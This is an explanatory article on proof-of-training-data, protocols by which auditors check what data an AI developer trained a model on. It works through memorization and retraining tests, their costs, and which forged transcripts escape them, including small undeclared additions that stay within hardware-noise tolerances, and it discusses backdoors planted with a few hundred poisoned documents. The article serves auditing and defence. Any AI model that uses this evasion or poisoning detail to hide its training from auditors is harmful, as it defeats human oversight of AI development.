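# Proof-of-training-data: how an auditor can check what data a model was trained on

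## What a proof of training data has to show

A proof-of-training-data is any protocol that lets a developer convince an outside auditor that particular data produced an AI model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) named and formally defined the problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* and proposed a first set of tests. They called these tests an opening proposal and did not claim they were provably secure.

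A developer might claim that its new language model was trained on no text about writing cyber-exploits, the programs that break into computers through flaws in other software. Leaving out harmful material can make a model less capable of causing harm. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities.

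An outsider has only the developer's word that such a filter was used. Querying the finished model helps somewhat, but Choi and colleagues note that a developer can hide a model's capabilities. Even if the auditor obtains a dataset from the developer, it may be false.

### How data becomes weights

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its weights. The developer starts by drawing them at random. A computer then takes a small batch of the data, measures how badly the current weights predict it (the loss), works out how the loss changes as each weight changes (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

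$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$$

Here $W_i$ stands for the weights after step $i$, $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$ for the average loss on the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which the developer chooses. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so training on the same documents in a different order, or from a different random start, leads to different final weights.

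Developers of large models routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A segment is the stretch of training between two successive checkpoints, together with its data. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments of roughly 490 million tokens (word fragments) each.

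The developer (the prover) gives the auditor (the verifier) a training transcript $T = \{D, M, \mathcal{W}\}$. Here $D is the data$ and $\mathcal{W}$ is the series of checkpoints from the random initial weights $W_0$ to the final weights $W^*$. $M$ contains everything else needed to repeat the run: the model's design, the update rule, the loss function, the random seeds and perhaps hardware details. Choi and colleagues make the strong assumption that the verifier may see all of this and will keep it secret, and they leave confidentiality to later work.

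### The definition

Suppose that data $D^*$ and settings $M^*$ really produced the weights $W^*$, and that the honest run also left some evidence $J^*$, in practice the checkpoints. The verifier's procedure $\mathcal{V}$ outputs 1 to accept and 0 to reject. A valid protocol must accept the truth with high probability:

$$\Pr[\mathcal{V}(D^*, M^*, J^*, W^*) = 1] \geq 1 - \delta_1$$

It must also reject, with high probability, every false account $(D, M, J)$ with $D \neq D^*$ that a computationally feasible cheater could construct:

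$$\Pr[\mathcal{V}(D, M, J, W^*) = 0] \geq 1 - \delta_2$$

Both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ must be much less than one half. The probabilities are over hardware noise in training and the verifier's random choices, and in the second formula also over the cheater's random choices. The cheater has the true transcript because it ran the training.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud did not prove that the tests they proposed in 2023 meet this standard. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, they explain that deep learning theory is not developed enough to support a guarantee against all cheaters, so they list types of attack and show a protocol that defeats them. Under their protocol, "verified" therefore means that a transcript passed tests designed to catch the forgeries known at the time.

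### Uniqueness and faithfulness

The 2023 preprint derives two conditions from the definition. Uniqueness means that, even with a great deal of time, the prover cannot find a second dataset that would have produced the same weights through honest training. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that did not come from training on the reported data.

A trivial forgery shows why the first condition is needed. A developer trains a model on exploit code and ends with weights $W^*$. The developer then writes a transcript that lists a harmless dataset of recipes and claims that the "random" starting weights were $W_0 = W^*$, with no training steps after that. Claiming a learning rate of zero would work just as well. A verifier who repeats this run gets exactly $W^*$, even though the recipes had no effect on the weights.

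Checking that each step is reproducible cannot close this gap. Thudi, Jia and colleagues pointed out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that, for an earlier type of training log, reproducing a step shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible. The verifier compares two huge lists of numbers by a single distance, and many different checkpoints can fall within the permitted limit.

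The protocol therefore has to restrict which training runs are acceptable and let the verifier confirm that the prover obeyed the restriction. Choi and colleagues do this by deriving the starting weights and the data order from the dataset. Even then, some models' weights can't be tied to a single dataset. A linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, ends up near the same weights from any starting point, so a prover could easily find a slightly altered dataset that leads to them too. Large neural networks can end up at many different weights, so Choi and colleagues argue informally that a second training run that obeys the restriction and reaches $W^*$ should be extremely hard to find. They leave open exactly which assumptions the argument needs.

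Faithfulness fails if the prover made up some checkpoints, trained on exploit code alongside the declared data (data addition), or skipped part of the declared data (data subtraction). Data addition is the lie that matters for the developer in the example, who claims that exploit code was absent from the training data. Evidence that the model was trained on every declared document doesn't rule out training on undeclared ones too. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses separate queries to check that a sample was in the training data and that it was not.

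### The covert adversary

How good the tests must be depends on the cheater. Choi and colleagues borrow the idea of a covert adversary from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell observed that designers usually assume participants will either follow the rules or do anything at all. A covert adversary falls between the two, since it will break any rule, but only if it expects to get away with it.

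A verifier can deter cheating without catching every lie. If a prover gains $G$ from an undetected lie and loses $L$ when caught, and the verifier catches lies with probability $p$, cheating is worthwhile only when $(1-p)G > pL$. If the penalty is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection is enough to remove the expected gain. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adds that the prover must commit to a transcript without knowing the verifier's methods. The verifier can keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so a cheater can't be sure of passing them.

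The assumption is weaker when exposure comes too late to hurt the prover. Shavit grants that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably. A government that wants the model badly enough might accept being found out a month later, so a moderate chance of detection would do very little to deter it.

### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

The idea began with *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), in which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues asked how a company could show that it had trained a model and not stolen it. Their plain-language account, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), compares the computation an owner used to train a model with the money an owner spent on a car. The honest trainer also holds checkpoints that a thief cannot guess, because training is too noisy to predict. A verifier picks some of these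 checkpoints, repeats the training steps that follow and compares the results with the trainer's.

In this scenario, the thief has the final weights, the dataset and the settings, but not the random choices behind the original run. A forgery counts only if it takes fewer resources than honest training. Jia and colleagues write the requirement as $\mathbb{E}[C_{\mathcal{T}}] \leq \mathbb{E}[C_{\mathcal{A}}]$, meaning that the expected resources for training must not exceed those for any forgery. Other researchers later showed that proofs under this first scheme can be forged, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust version as an open problem.

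In March 2023 Shavit needed something stronger for a plan that would let governments check compliance with rules on large training runs through the chips that carry them out. There the suspect is the party that trained the model, which knows the true transcript and wants to pass off an edited one. Shavit called the problem proof-of-training-transcript. A forgery is a transcript that differs substantially from the original, either in its data (measured by the number of data points inserted or deleted) or in its hyperparameters, the settings in $M$.

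The cheater may also use more computation than the original run took. Shavit's example is a developer who would use twice the computation to carry out a forbidden run unnoticed. The definition therefore sets no fixed limit on the cheater's computation. Its measure of a protocol's strength is $F$, the least time in which any method could reliably produce a forgery that passes, and the designer tries to make $F$ as large as possible.

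Proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud defined later the same year, drops the hyperparameters. Only a false dataset counts as a forgery, although a false learning rate may still help a prover conceal one. The cheater may use any feasible amount of computation. As written, the definition is also stricter about data than Shavit's, since a single altered document makes $D \neq D^*$, whereas Shavit allows a margin. Choi and colleagues observe that any valid proof-of-training-data would also be a proof-of-learning, because one can calculate the amount of computation from the size of the dataset. The reverse does not hold, because a developer can prove that it did an enormous amount of computation and still lie about what it trained on.

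### Why not repeat the whole run?

The verifier could repeat the entire training run and compare the final weights with the developer's, but this would be too expensive to do routinely. A government that audited every developer this way would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined.

The weights would not match either. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. In standard double precision, adding 1 to ten quadrillion and then subtracting ten quadrillion gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, explain that different chips sum the same numbers in different orders, so honest reruns diverge. These differences compound over a long run. Jia and colleagues report that the same starting weights and batch order can lead to vastly different final weights on different processors.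 Engineers can force exact agreement with controlled software or logs of every rounding decision, but Su and colleagues judge this hard to deploy in optimized training systems and often expensive.

Even an exact rerun with unlimited compute would confirm the recipe forgery, because that transcript really does end in $W^*$. A rerun can show that a transcript is consistent, but showing that it is the only transcript that leads to those weights requires something else.

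In principle, a prover could also use cryptography, attaching a zero-knowledge proof to every training step. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Choi and colleagues found cryptographic methods too slow to be practical in 2023. In 2026, Liu and Sharma still find them usually too slow, citing a system that takes just under a second per update for a model of 10 million weights, less than a tenth the size of the small GPT-2 above.

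An auditor can still check samples and look for signs of tampering, using far less compute than training took. Such a check will almost certainly miss a lie about a handful of documents, so Choi and colleagues concentrate on lies about a substantial fraction of the data.

### Six things a verifier may want to know

Whether that is good enough depends on what the transcript is for. An appendix to the preprint lists six purposes, each with its own motive for lying and its own standard of success. In the table, $n$ is the number of data points the prover declares.

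| Question for the verifier | Why a prover would lie | What the test must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Did the training include data from a forbidden source, such as exploit code? | To avoid scrutiny of an ability | Rule out $kn$ extra points from a second source |
| Did the prover use more data than declared? | To stay below a threshold for oversight | Detect more than $kn$ points, for some $k > 1$ |
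| Did training start from an existing model's weights? | To hide earlier data and computing, or to copy another's work | Make it cryptographically hard to pass old weights off as a fresh start |
| Does the model have a backdoor, an improbable input that triggers forbidden behaviour? | To hide abilities or keep unauthorized access | Let an audit of the code or data find backdoors reliably |
| Did the prover use at least the required amount of data? | To save computing, or to skip required safety training | Detect fewer than $cn$ points, for some $c < 1$ |
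| Did the training include one particular data point? | To hide copyrighted or uncurated material | Decide whether that point went in |

A test that serves one of these aims may not serve another. Finding traces of the declared data in the checkpoints helps with the fifth aim, which concerns too little training. It is nearly useless for the second, because a developer can add a billion undeclared documents without disturbing the traces of the declared ones. Ruling out backdoors takes more than an honest transcript, because somebody must still search the data, and a few poisoned documents are easy to overlook.

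The claim about cyber-exploits can fall under the first question or the sixth. If the worry is a large body of exploit code, a test that detects only sizeable additions may be enough. If one detailed manual would break the rule, the verifier needs to check for a single document, which the 2023 protocol cannot do.

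## How the audit is carried out, step by step

An appendix to the 2023 paper describes the audit as a sequence of checks. The protocol begins before training because most of these checks work only if the prover chose the starting weights and the order of the data in a prescribed way.

### Before training: a seed made from the data

The prover computes a hash of every data point. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes unpredictably if the file changes at all. The prover joins these hashes end to end, adds a 32-bit number of its own choice and hashes the result:

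$$s = H\big(h_1 \circ h_2 \circ \cdots \circ h_n \circ s_{rand}\big), \qquad h_j = H(d_j)$$

Here $H$ is a publicly known hash function, $h_j$ is the hash of data point $d_j$, and $\circ$ means concatenation. The prover chooses the number $s_{rand}$, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. Two public pseudorandom generators then use the seed $s$, one to produce the initial weights $W_0$ and the other to shuffle the data. The prover trains on the data in that order, except for the last few points, which it holds out as a validation set.

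If the prover deletes one comma from one document, that document's hash changes, which changes the seed. The new seed gives entirely different starting weights and a new shuffle, so a document from segment 3 could land in any segment. This is a problem for a prover who trained on exploit code and later wants to declare a cleaned dataset, because the cleaned dataset implies an order that the real run did not follow. The check works even if the prover didn't publish the seed in advance, because the checkpoints carry traces of the real order.

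The seed also prevents a subtler forgery, in which an attacker who knows a model's current weights crafts a batch of data whose gradient pushes them in a chosen direction, such as towards $W^*$. The weights at every step depend on the seed, and the seed depends on the batch, so the attacker cannot know the weights while writing the data. Choi and colleagues say that data that pushes in the same direction from almost any weights might get around this, but they knew of no method for making it.

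### Could a prover search for a convenient start?

The prover can no longer declare its finished weights as a "random" start, as it could in the recipe forgery, but it can still search for a favorable seed. Every new $s_{rand}$ and every trivial edit to the data gives another seed, and one of them might produce starting weights from which honest training on the false dataset ends at $W^*$.

Choi and colleagues argue informally, from a symmetry, that this search is hopeless for large networks. If two units in a hidden layer swap places, along with their connections, the network computes the same function, although its list of weights has changed. A layer of 100 units has 100!, or about $10^{158}$, such arrangements. If the starting weights are rearranged, training ends at the same final weights, rearranged in the same way. The usual random initialization makes every arrangement equally likely,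 so training is equally likely to end at each of the rearranged end points. If these end points all lie more than $2r$ apart, at most one of them can lie within distance $r$ of $W^*$. A prover who needs to land there would have to try an astronomical number of seeds.

Other research supports the premises. *Model Merging* (2026) names this symmetry as a major reason why models that compute the same function can have very different weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used it to test whether two models came from independent random starts. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 models, they identified all 69 pairs with a shared origin, even when one model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, distinguished models that differed only in their random start, which leaves lasting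 preferences for certain tokens. However, *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the initial weights influence a model's output less as training continues. None of these studies involved an adversary searching for a convenient start.

Linear models are one exception, as explained above. Choi and colleagues give another, a two-layer network trained on data whose labels are all zero. Every run ends with all the weights at zero, so rearranging them changes nothing. The argument holds only if the rearranged solutions are far apart. For a particular model, the verifier can check this by shuffling the hidden units of $W^*$ and calculating how far the weights move.

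### The opening checks

After training, the prover hands over the transcript. The verifier confirms that the last checkpoint is $W^*$, hashes the dataset, and recomputes the seed, the data order and the validation set. It then compares the reported $W_0$ with the generator's output and rejects the transcript if they differ.

These checks take little compute, but they don't verify the checkpoints in between, which the prover could have made up. Repeating all the training would take too much compute, so Choi and colleagues looked for a more easily checked sign that a checkpoint came from the data declared for it.

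### The memorization effect

A model tends to predict text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this advantage by subtracting the model's loss on a data point $d$ from its average loss on the validation set $D_v$:

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}[\mathcal{L}(d', W)] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

The jump between two successive checkpoints is usually more informative than the level, because some documents are easy to predict at any time:

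$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the average validation loss falls from 3.30 to 3.28 over a segment, while the loss on one declared document falls from 3.35 to 3.18. Memorization of that document, which is the average validation loss minus the document's loss, rises by 0.15, from −0.05 to 0.10. This increase excludes the general improvement of 0.02.

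In the GPT-2 run, which covered about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, average memorization of each segment was highest at the checkpoint saved immediately after training on that segment and gradually declined afterward. Memorization of most individual data points in a segment also jumped by more than the median, so a few outliers don't explain the pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers compared the checkpoints with a different data order, but remained when they trained on the same data a second time in a new order.

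They found the same effect in models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models developed by the research group EleutherAI, which published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models. It had nearly vanished in the smallest model by the last 18 checkpoints, where the jumps for declared and held-out text overlapped closely, but it was still clear in the largest model at the end. This trend is encouraging for audits of big models, although a billion weights is small by current standards.

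The late weakening probably occurs because developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested this on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage late in its training with 7,814 documents swapped into the data. A coin flip decided which document of each matched pair went in. They then compared the results with the institute's own run, which did not include the swaps. A document's trace was not measurable before the model saw it, then rose to a sharp peak and declined. The peak was almost four times as high for documents seen in the first 4,000 updates as for those seen after update 20,000, when the learning rate was close to zero.

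Banaei and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of a document's position in the training data. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) helps separate them because it used a constant learning rate to train a model with 100 million weights. The model's forgetting curves, measured at points between 20 billion and 500 billion tokens of training, coincided, so how long the model had been trained made no visible difference by itself.

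Developers train many models on far more data per weight than Choi and colleagues used, which may weaken the signal a verifier relies on. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, found that a finished model's advantage on its best-retained training data shrinks as the number of tokens per weight grows. But even after OLMo 2 1B had trained on 4 trillion tokens, about 4,000 per weight, Banaei and colleagues could measure the average trace left by a single exposure. A verifier can probably compensate for a weaker signal by sampling more documents.

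A single document is rarely enough to detect training. At the end of the OLMo stage, Banaei and colleagues found that the inserted document had gained more than its held-out partner in 85% of pairs, yet they could not reliably tell whether any particular document had been inserted. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test at the 5% level had an 80% chance of detecting the training. The model had also improved on scientific papers it had never seen, because it had seen similar ones, and this gain was nearly twice the effect of seeing the paper itself. The random shuffle protects the audit from confusing the two effects, since every segment and the validation set contain roughly the same mix of subjects.

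### Testing the data order

To check that a checkpoint matches the segment declared for it, the verifier samples documents from the whole training set and finds their median jump at that checkpoint. It then samples documents from the declared segment and counts how many have a jump above that median. If the segment had no special connection to the checkpoint, each document would have an even chance of being above the median.

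As an illustration, suppose that 65 of 100 documents sampled from segment 10 of the 18-segment run exceed the median. The probability of 65 or more heads in 100 fair coin tosses is about 0.002, so the declared segment explains the checkpoint better than a random selection would. The verifier can also pool the segments. If only 55% of 1,800 documents sampled across all 18 segments exceeded the median, the probability of getting at least that many by chance would be about 0.00001.

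If a segment fails, the verifier tests it again with a larger sample. If it fails again, the verifier either rejects the transcript or investigates further, for example by retraining the segment. The test can show which segment a document was in but not where in that segment, so the prover must save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

Finished models also retain traces of the order in which they saw their training data, because they tend to predict text seen later in training slightly better. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this effect to test whether one model derives from another. They measured how well a model predicts samples of the original's training text and correlated the results with the order in which the original had seen them. The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but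 clear with up to a million short samples. Because the developer had shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model should show no correlation, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a false alarm. The signal was stronger in larger models and usually survived fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use.

Kuditipudi and colleagues' test revealed by accident that one Pythia model, with 2.8 billion weights, had almost certainly been mislabelled. EleutherAI documented the model as trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found no correlation with the order of that version, but they found a correlation with the order of the original dataset so strong that chance would produce it about once in $10^{60}$ tries. Choi and colleagues did not use this model. An auditor could run the same test on $W^*$ without any intermediate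 checkpoints.

### How much of the data could the prover have skipped?

A segment can pass the order test even if the prover trained on only part of it. The verifier therefore estimates the largest fraction $\kappa$ that the prover could have skipped.

It starts with the validation documents, which the model has never seen, and finds the value below which the lowest 10% of their jumps fall. Few documents that the model did train on should fall below this cutoff, while skipped documents should do so about as often as the validation documents. Write $F(\Pi_i)$ for the fraction of the declared segment below the cutoff, $F(D_v)$ for the same fraction of the validation set, and $F_{\text{trained}}$ for the fraction among documents the prover really used. Then

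$$F(\Pi_i) = \kappa F(D_v) + (1-\kappa) F_{\text{trained}} \geq \kappa F(D_v)$$

and dividing by $F(D_v)$ gives the bound:

$$\lambda = \frac{F(\Pi_i)}{F(D_v)} \geq \kappa$$

Suppose that 2% of the declared documents in segment 10 fall below the cutoff, compared with 10% of the validation documents. Then $\lambda = 0.02/0.10 = 0.2$, so the prover skipped at most about a fifth of the segment. It may have skipped nothing, since the model could have been trained on every document in the segment and been little affected by 2% of them.

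This estimate needs a larger sample than the order test, since 2% of 100 documents is only two. One percent of a segment in the GPT-2 run is about 4,800 passages of 1,024 tokens, and 96 of them would fall below the cutoff. The estimate of $\lambda$ would then vary by chance between roughly 0.16 and 0.24.

The bound is more useful the closer it comes to zero for an honest segment. For the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, it was about 0.05 even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints. For the 70-million-weight model, it was too loose to be very informative. Choi and colleagues concede in the NeurIPS version that $\lambda$ can fall slightly below the true skipped fraction, because skipped documents may not fall below the cutoff at exactly the same rate as validation documents. Their derivation assumes that the prover skips documents at random, but a dishonest prover can choose which ones to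 skip.

### Choosing segments to retrain

A high $\lambda$ doesn't prove that the prover cheated. The verifier puts the segment on a list for retraining, and two further checks can add to that list:

- The average validation loss should change smoothly from one checkpoint to the next. A sudden rise or fall is suspicious.
- The distance between successive checkpoints, $\|W_i - W_{i-1}\|$, should be similar to that of neighbouring segments. Undeclared extra training can make it unusually large.

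Choi and colleagues leave the exact thresholds to future work. A stricter threshold catches more dishonest segments but also sends more honest ones to be retrained, so the choice depends on how much retraining the verifier can do.

The verifier also picks some segments at random to retrain, which shows how far the weights should have moved. This is needed because if a prover had trained on undeclared data in every segment, all the distances would be larger and none would stand out from its neighbours.

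### Retraining a segment

For each segment on the list, the verifier loads the reported checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the declared data in the declared order and obtains its own version of the next checkpoint, $\hat{W}_i$. It compares this with the reported $W_i$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\big)}$$

The denominator is the average distance the two runs moved from their shared starting point. If both moved 10 units and ended 1 unit apart, the error is 0.1. An exact match gives 0, and two equally long moves at right angles give $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance $\epsilon$, which must allow for hardware noise. If a segment fails, the verifier can retrain it several times to see whether the reported checkpoint lies well outside the normal spread of retrained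 results.

The auditor retrains each segment from a reported checkpoint, which keeps the noise small because the model can drift only over that segment. Over a whole run, the drift can grow large enough to make the comparison useless. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined reruns of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that used the same starting weights and data order as the original but were slightly disturbed early on. By the end, they were about as far from the original as runs that had used a different data order.

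The formula omits the running averages of past gradients that common training methods carry from step to step. The prover would need to save these along with the weights. Banaei and colleagues, for example, loaded both when they restarted OLMo 2 1B from a released checkpoint.

### What the audit costs

Before training, the prover only has to hash each data point once, which adds negligible work. The verifier repeats the hashing and must also run the loss tests and the retraining.

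For the loss tests, it samples 1% of the data. It needs losses for the declared documents at two checkpoints, before and after their segment, and for the validation sample and the training-wide sample at one new checkpoint each. (If it uses the same two samples throughout, it already has their losses at the previous checkpoint.) That makes four measurements per sampled document. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so the total is

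$$\frac{4 \times 0.01}{3} \approx 1.3\%$$

of the cost of training. Retraining is much more expensive. In the 18-segment run, retraining segment 10 and one segment chosen at random would add 2/18, or 11%, and bring the audit to about 12% of the original computation. The scheme that Liu and Sharma proposed in 2026 puts more of the burden on the prover, whose training took up to 1.19 times as long in their test with a 2-billion-weight model.

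A verifier with limited compute can ask for more frequent checkpoints. With 180 segments instead of 18, retraining two of them would take only 1.1% of the compute used for the original run, but it would also check only a tenth as much of the run.

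## Which false records the tests catch and which they miss

Choi and colleagues tested the audit on transcripts they forged themselves. They used GPT-2 runs with 18 segments for most of the forgeries and repeated the experiments on Pythia models. They offer the forgeries as a starting point and don't claim to have covered every kind.

### Two runs joined together

A prover can report the first half of one training run and the second half of another as a single run. The final weights come from the second run, but the transcript omits the data from that run's first half. If the second run began with exploit code, the verifier sees the first run's harmless data in its place.

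In one false record, Choi and colleagues switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. Separate runs end up far apart, so the distance across the join was much larger than the distances between neighboring checkpoints. An auditor would therefore select that segment for retraining.

The verifier can find a second sign in the model's memorization, without retraining anything. At the join, the fading traces of earlier segments stopped abruptly, because the second run had not just trained on the data listed before it. To see this, the verifier must calculate losses at several neighbouring checkpoints. Choi and colleagues treat this step as optional and leave it out of their 1.3% compute estimate.

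### Invented checkpoints

The large jump disappears if the prover fills the gap with made-up checkpoints. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint and calculated the later ones as weighted averages of that checkpoint and a final one. The validation loss looked normal and no single step was suspiciously large.

The memorization test still exposed the forgery with a sample of only 1% of the data, because the averaged checkpoints lacked the usual peak in memorization after each segment. The result was the same for the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, where the invented checkpoints lay between the 67th and the 80th.

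The test shows that a checkpoint had some training on its declared segment, but not that it came from that training alone. Invented checkpoints could therefore pass if each had been trained briefly on its declared segment. Choi and colleagues suggest that the extra movement in the weights might show up in the distances between checkpoints, but they did not test this.

### Data the prover never used

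In data subtraction, the prover claims to have trained on more data than it did. For example, it might report completing all the required safety training after skipping half. Choi and colleagues left out 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the data and calculated the bound $\lambda$ from a 1% sample, using 20 random seeds.

For honest segments the bound was close to zero, and it consistently separated them from segments with even a small subtraction. When half the data was missing, the declared documents split into two visible groups, one with the usual jump in memorization and one without. The bound was also tight for the 410-million-weight Pythia model. It was loose at 70 million weights, but that probably matters little in practice because regulators care about far larger models.

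Choi and colleagues did not retrain the segments with missing data to confirm the subtraction. They infer from their experiments with added data that the weights would differ. The inference seems safe for a 50% subtraction and less certain for 5%.

### Data the prover left out of the record

Data addition, in which a developer trains on data it leaves out of the record, is the hard case to detect. The verifier needs a document to test whether the model memorized it, and a developer that secretly trained on exploit code will not hand the code over.

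Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to the 1st, 10th or 18th segment of the GPT-2 run. They added either 50% more data from the same web text or 5% more data from GitHub code, and used four random seeds. 5% of a segment is about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of all the training data.

The memorization test on a 1% sample showed no difference from an honest run, but the other two checks did. The weights moved visibly farther in the altered segment than in its neighbours. When the researchers retrained that segment, the reported checkpoint was farther from the retrained one than honest reruns were from each other. On the 70-million-weight Pythia model, retraining also revealed an addition of about 3% (1/32) of the same kind of data.

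Retraining works only on the segments the verifier chooses. If an addition is large and confined to a few segments, the unusual weight changes show where to look. If the prover added data throughout the run, a random choice is likely to hit an altered segment. Suppose that the prover altered $a$ of $m$ segments and the verifier retrains $r$ at random. The probability of choosing at least one altered segment is

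$$P = 1 - \binom{m-a}{r} \Big/ \binom{m}{r}$$

If the verifier retrains two of 18 segments at random, the chance that at least one contains an addition spread over nine segments is $1 - \frac{9}{18}\cdot\frac{8}{17}$, or 76%. For an addition confined to one segment, the chance is $\frac{2}{18}$, or 11%, and the verifier would have to retrain 17 segments to raise it above 90%.

Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition within a few segments would escape their defenses. An 11% chance of exposure could still deter a covert adversary if the penalty is large enough. But the chance is 11% only if retraining an altered segment always reveals the alteration.

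### How closely must a rerun match?

That assumption looks doubtful for subtle changes. Su and colleagues studied a scenario in which a customer pays an outside company to fine-tune a model, and the company secretly adjusts the updates so that the model gives particular wrong answers. They measured how often this succeeded when the adjustments had to be small enough to pass a given check.

With no check, the manipulation changed 86% of the targeted predictions of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. Adding a memorization score modelled on the 2023 tests left the figure at 86%. Su and colleagues tested only the memorization score, not the segment retraining that the full protocol also includes.

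Their results for retraining are more worrying. They tested a simple version of the check, in which the verifier accepts a checkpoint if its distance from the retrained weights is no greater than the largest distance between honest reruns. When the verifier repeated one step at a time, no manipulation of Qwen3-4B succeeded. With 400 steps between checkpoints, 31% succeeded, and with 2,000 steps, all of them did. Differences between chips build up over a longer rerun, so the verifier must tolerate a larger distance, which leaves room for a small deliberate change. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, 60% of manipulations succeeded even when the verifier repeated one step at a time.

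Choi and colleagues' retraining test also relies on a distance between weights, although they scale it differently. Their GPT-2 segments were 1,000 steps long. The test detected 25 million tokens of undeclared code, but it would probably miss a much smaller change designed to stay within the tolerance.

Su and colleagues propose comparing gradients instead. The verifier retrains the segment, then calculates the gradient on the same batch of data at both the retrained and the reported checkpoint. It compares the distribution of differences between the two gradients, not just their total size, with the distribution found among honest reruns on different chips. None of the targeted manipulations passed this check, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. But the limits on acceptable differences come from experiments on particular models and hardware, so a substantial change in either could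 make them invalid.

To catch a false record, the verifier must still check a segment that was altered. In Su and colleagues' system, the company pays a deposit that it loses if it fails an audit. In their worked example with 2,000-step segments, auditing 5% of the run instead of 1% cut the deposit needed to deter cheating from about $2,436 to $493.

### Small additions, backdoors and copyright

Small additions matter because they can plant backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to do this in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, however much clean data surrounded them. Choi and colleagues tested only far larger additions, and they say their protocol cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations.

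They list other gaps. Someone could plant a backdoor by slightly editing the weights, without using any data, and a change that small would fall within the tolerance for hardware noise. A prover could also report a false learning rate to disguise how far the weights should have moved. Retraining the segment at the reported rate ought to reveal the false report, but the verifier would have less reason to pick that segment for retraining.

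A prover could also combine forgeries by replacing some of the declared data with undeclared data. The amount of training then stays the same, and the weight changes may look normal. The subtraction test should still flag the missing documents if there are enough of them, but its reliability here is unknown because Choi and colleagues tested each kind of forgery separately. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* makes the same criticism and adds that the experiments covered only language models. Image models often make many more passes over less data, and Choi and colleagues expect that the memorization tests may need changes for them.

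Copyright cases differ slightly because the publisher has the books it suspects the developer used. The verifier can measure the model's loss on them at every checkpoint, whether or not the developer declared them. The OLMo experiments described above showed that one document leaves too weak a trace, but a publisher with many works might get a clear answer if it also had comparable texts that the developer could not have used.

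*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests this kind of test, known as membership inference, as an alternative way to verify training data. It lists as an unsolved problem how to prove that a model was *not* trained on a given work. Checking whether a developer used licensed data correctly may also require new legal rules, because even a complete list of the training data would not show what the license allowed.

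### Reinforcement learning

The 2023 protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then produces the next set of answers. These answers are the training data, and they do not exist before training starts, so the prover cannot hash them in advance to fix the starting weights and the data order.

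Choi and colleagues extended their protocol to data that arrives in installments. The prover makes a new seed from each installment before training on it. This works if each installment is too large for the prover to search through possible orders for a convenient one. Reinforcement learning removes the protection against data crafted to suit the current weights, because those weights produce the data and the prover therefore knows them before the data exists. Choi and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

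According to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), developers typically discard the model's answers after the round of updates that uses them. If a prover kept the answers, a verifier could retrain a segment on them to check that they led to the next checkpoint, but this would not show that the model had produced them.

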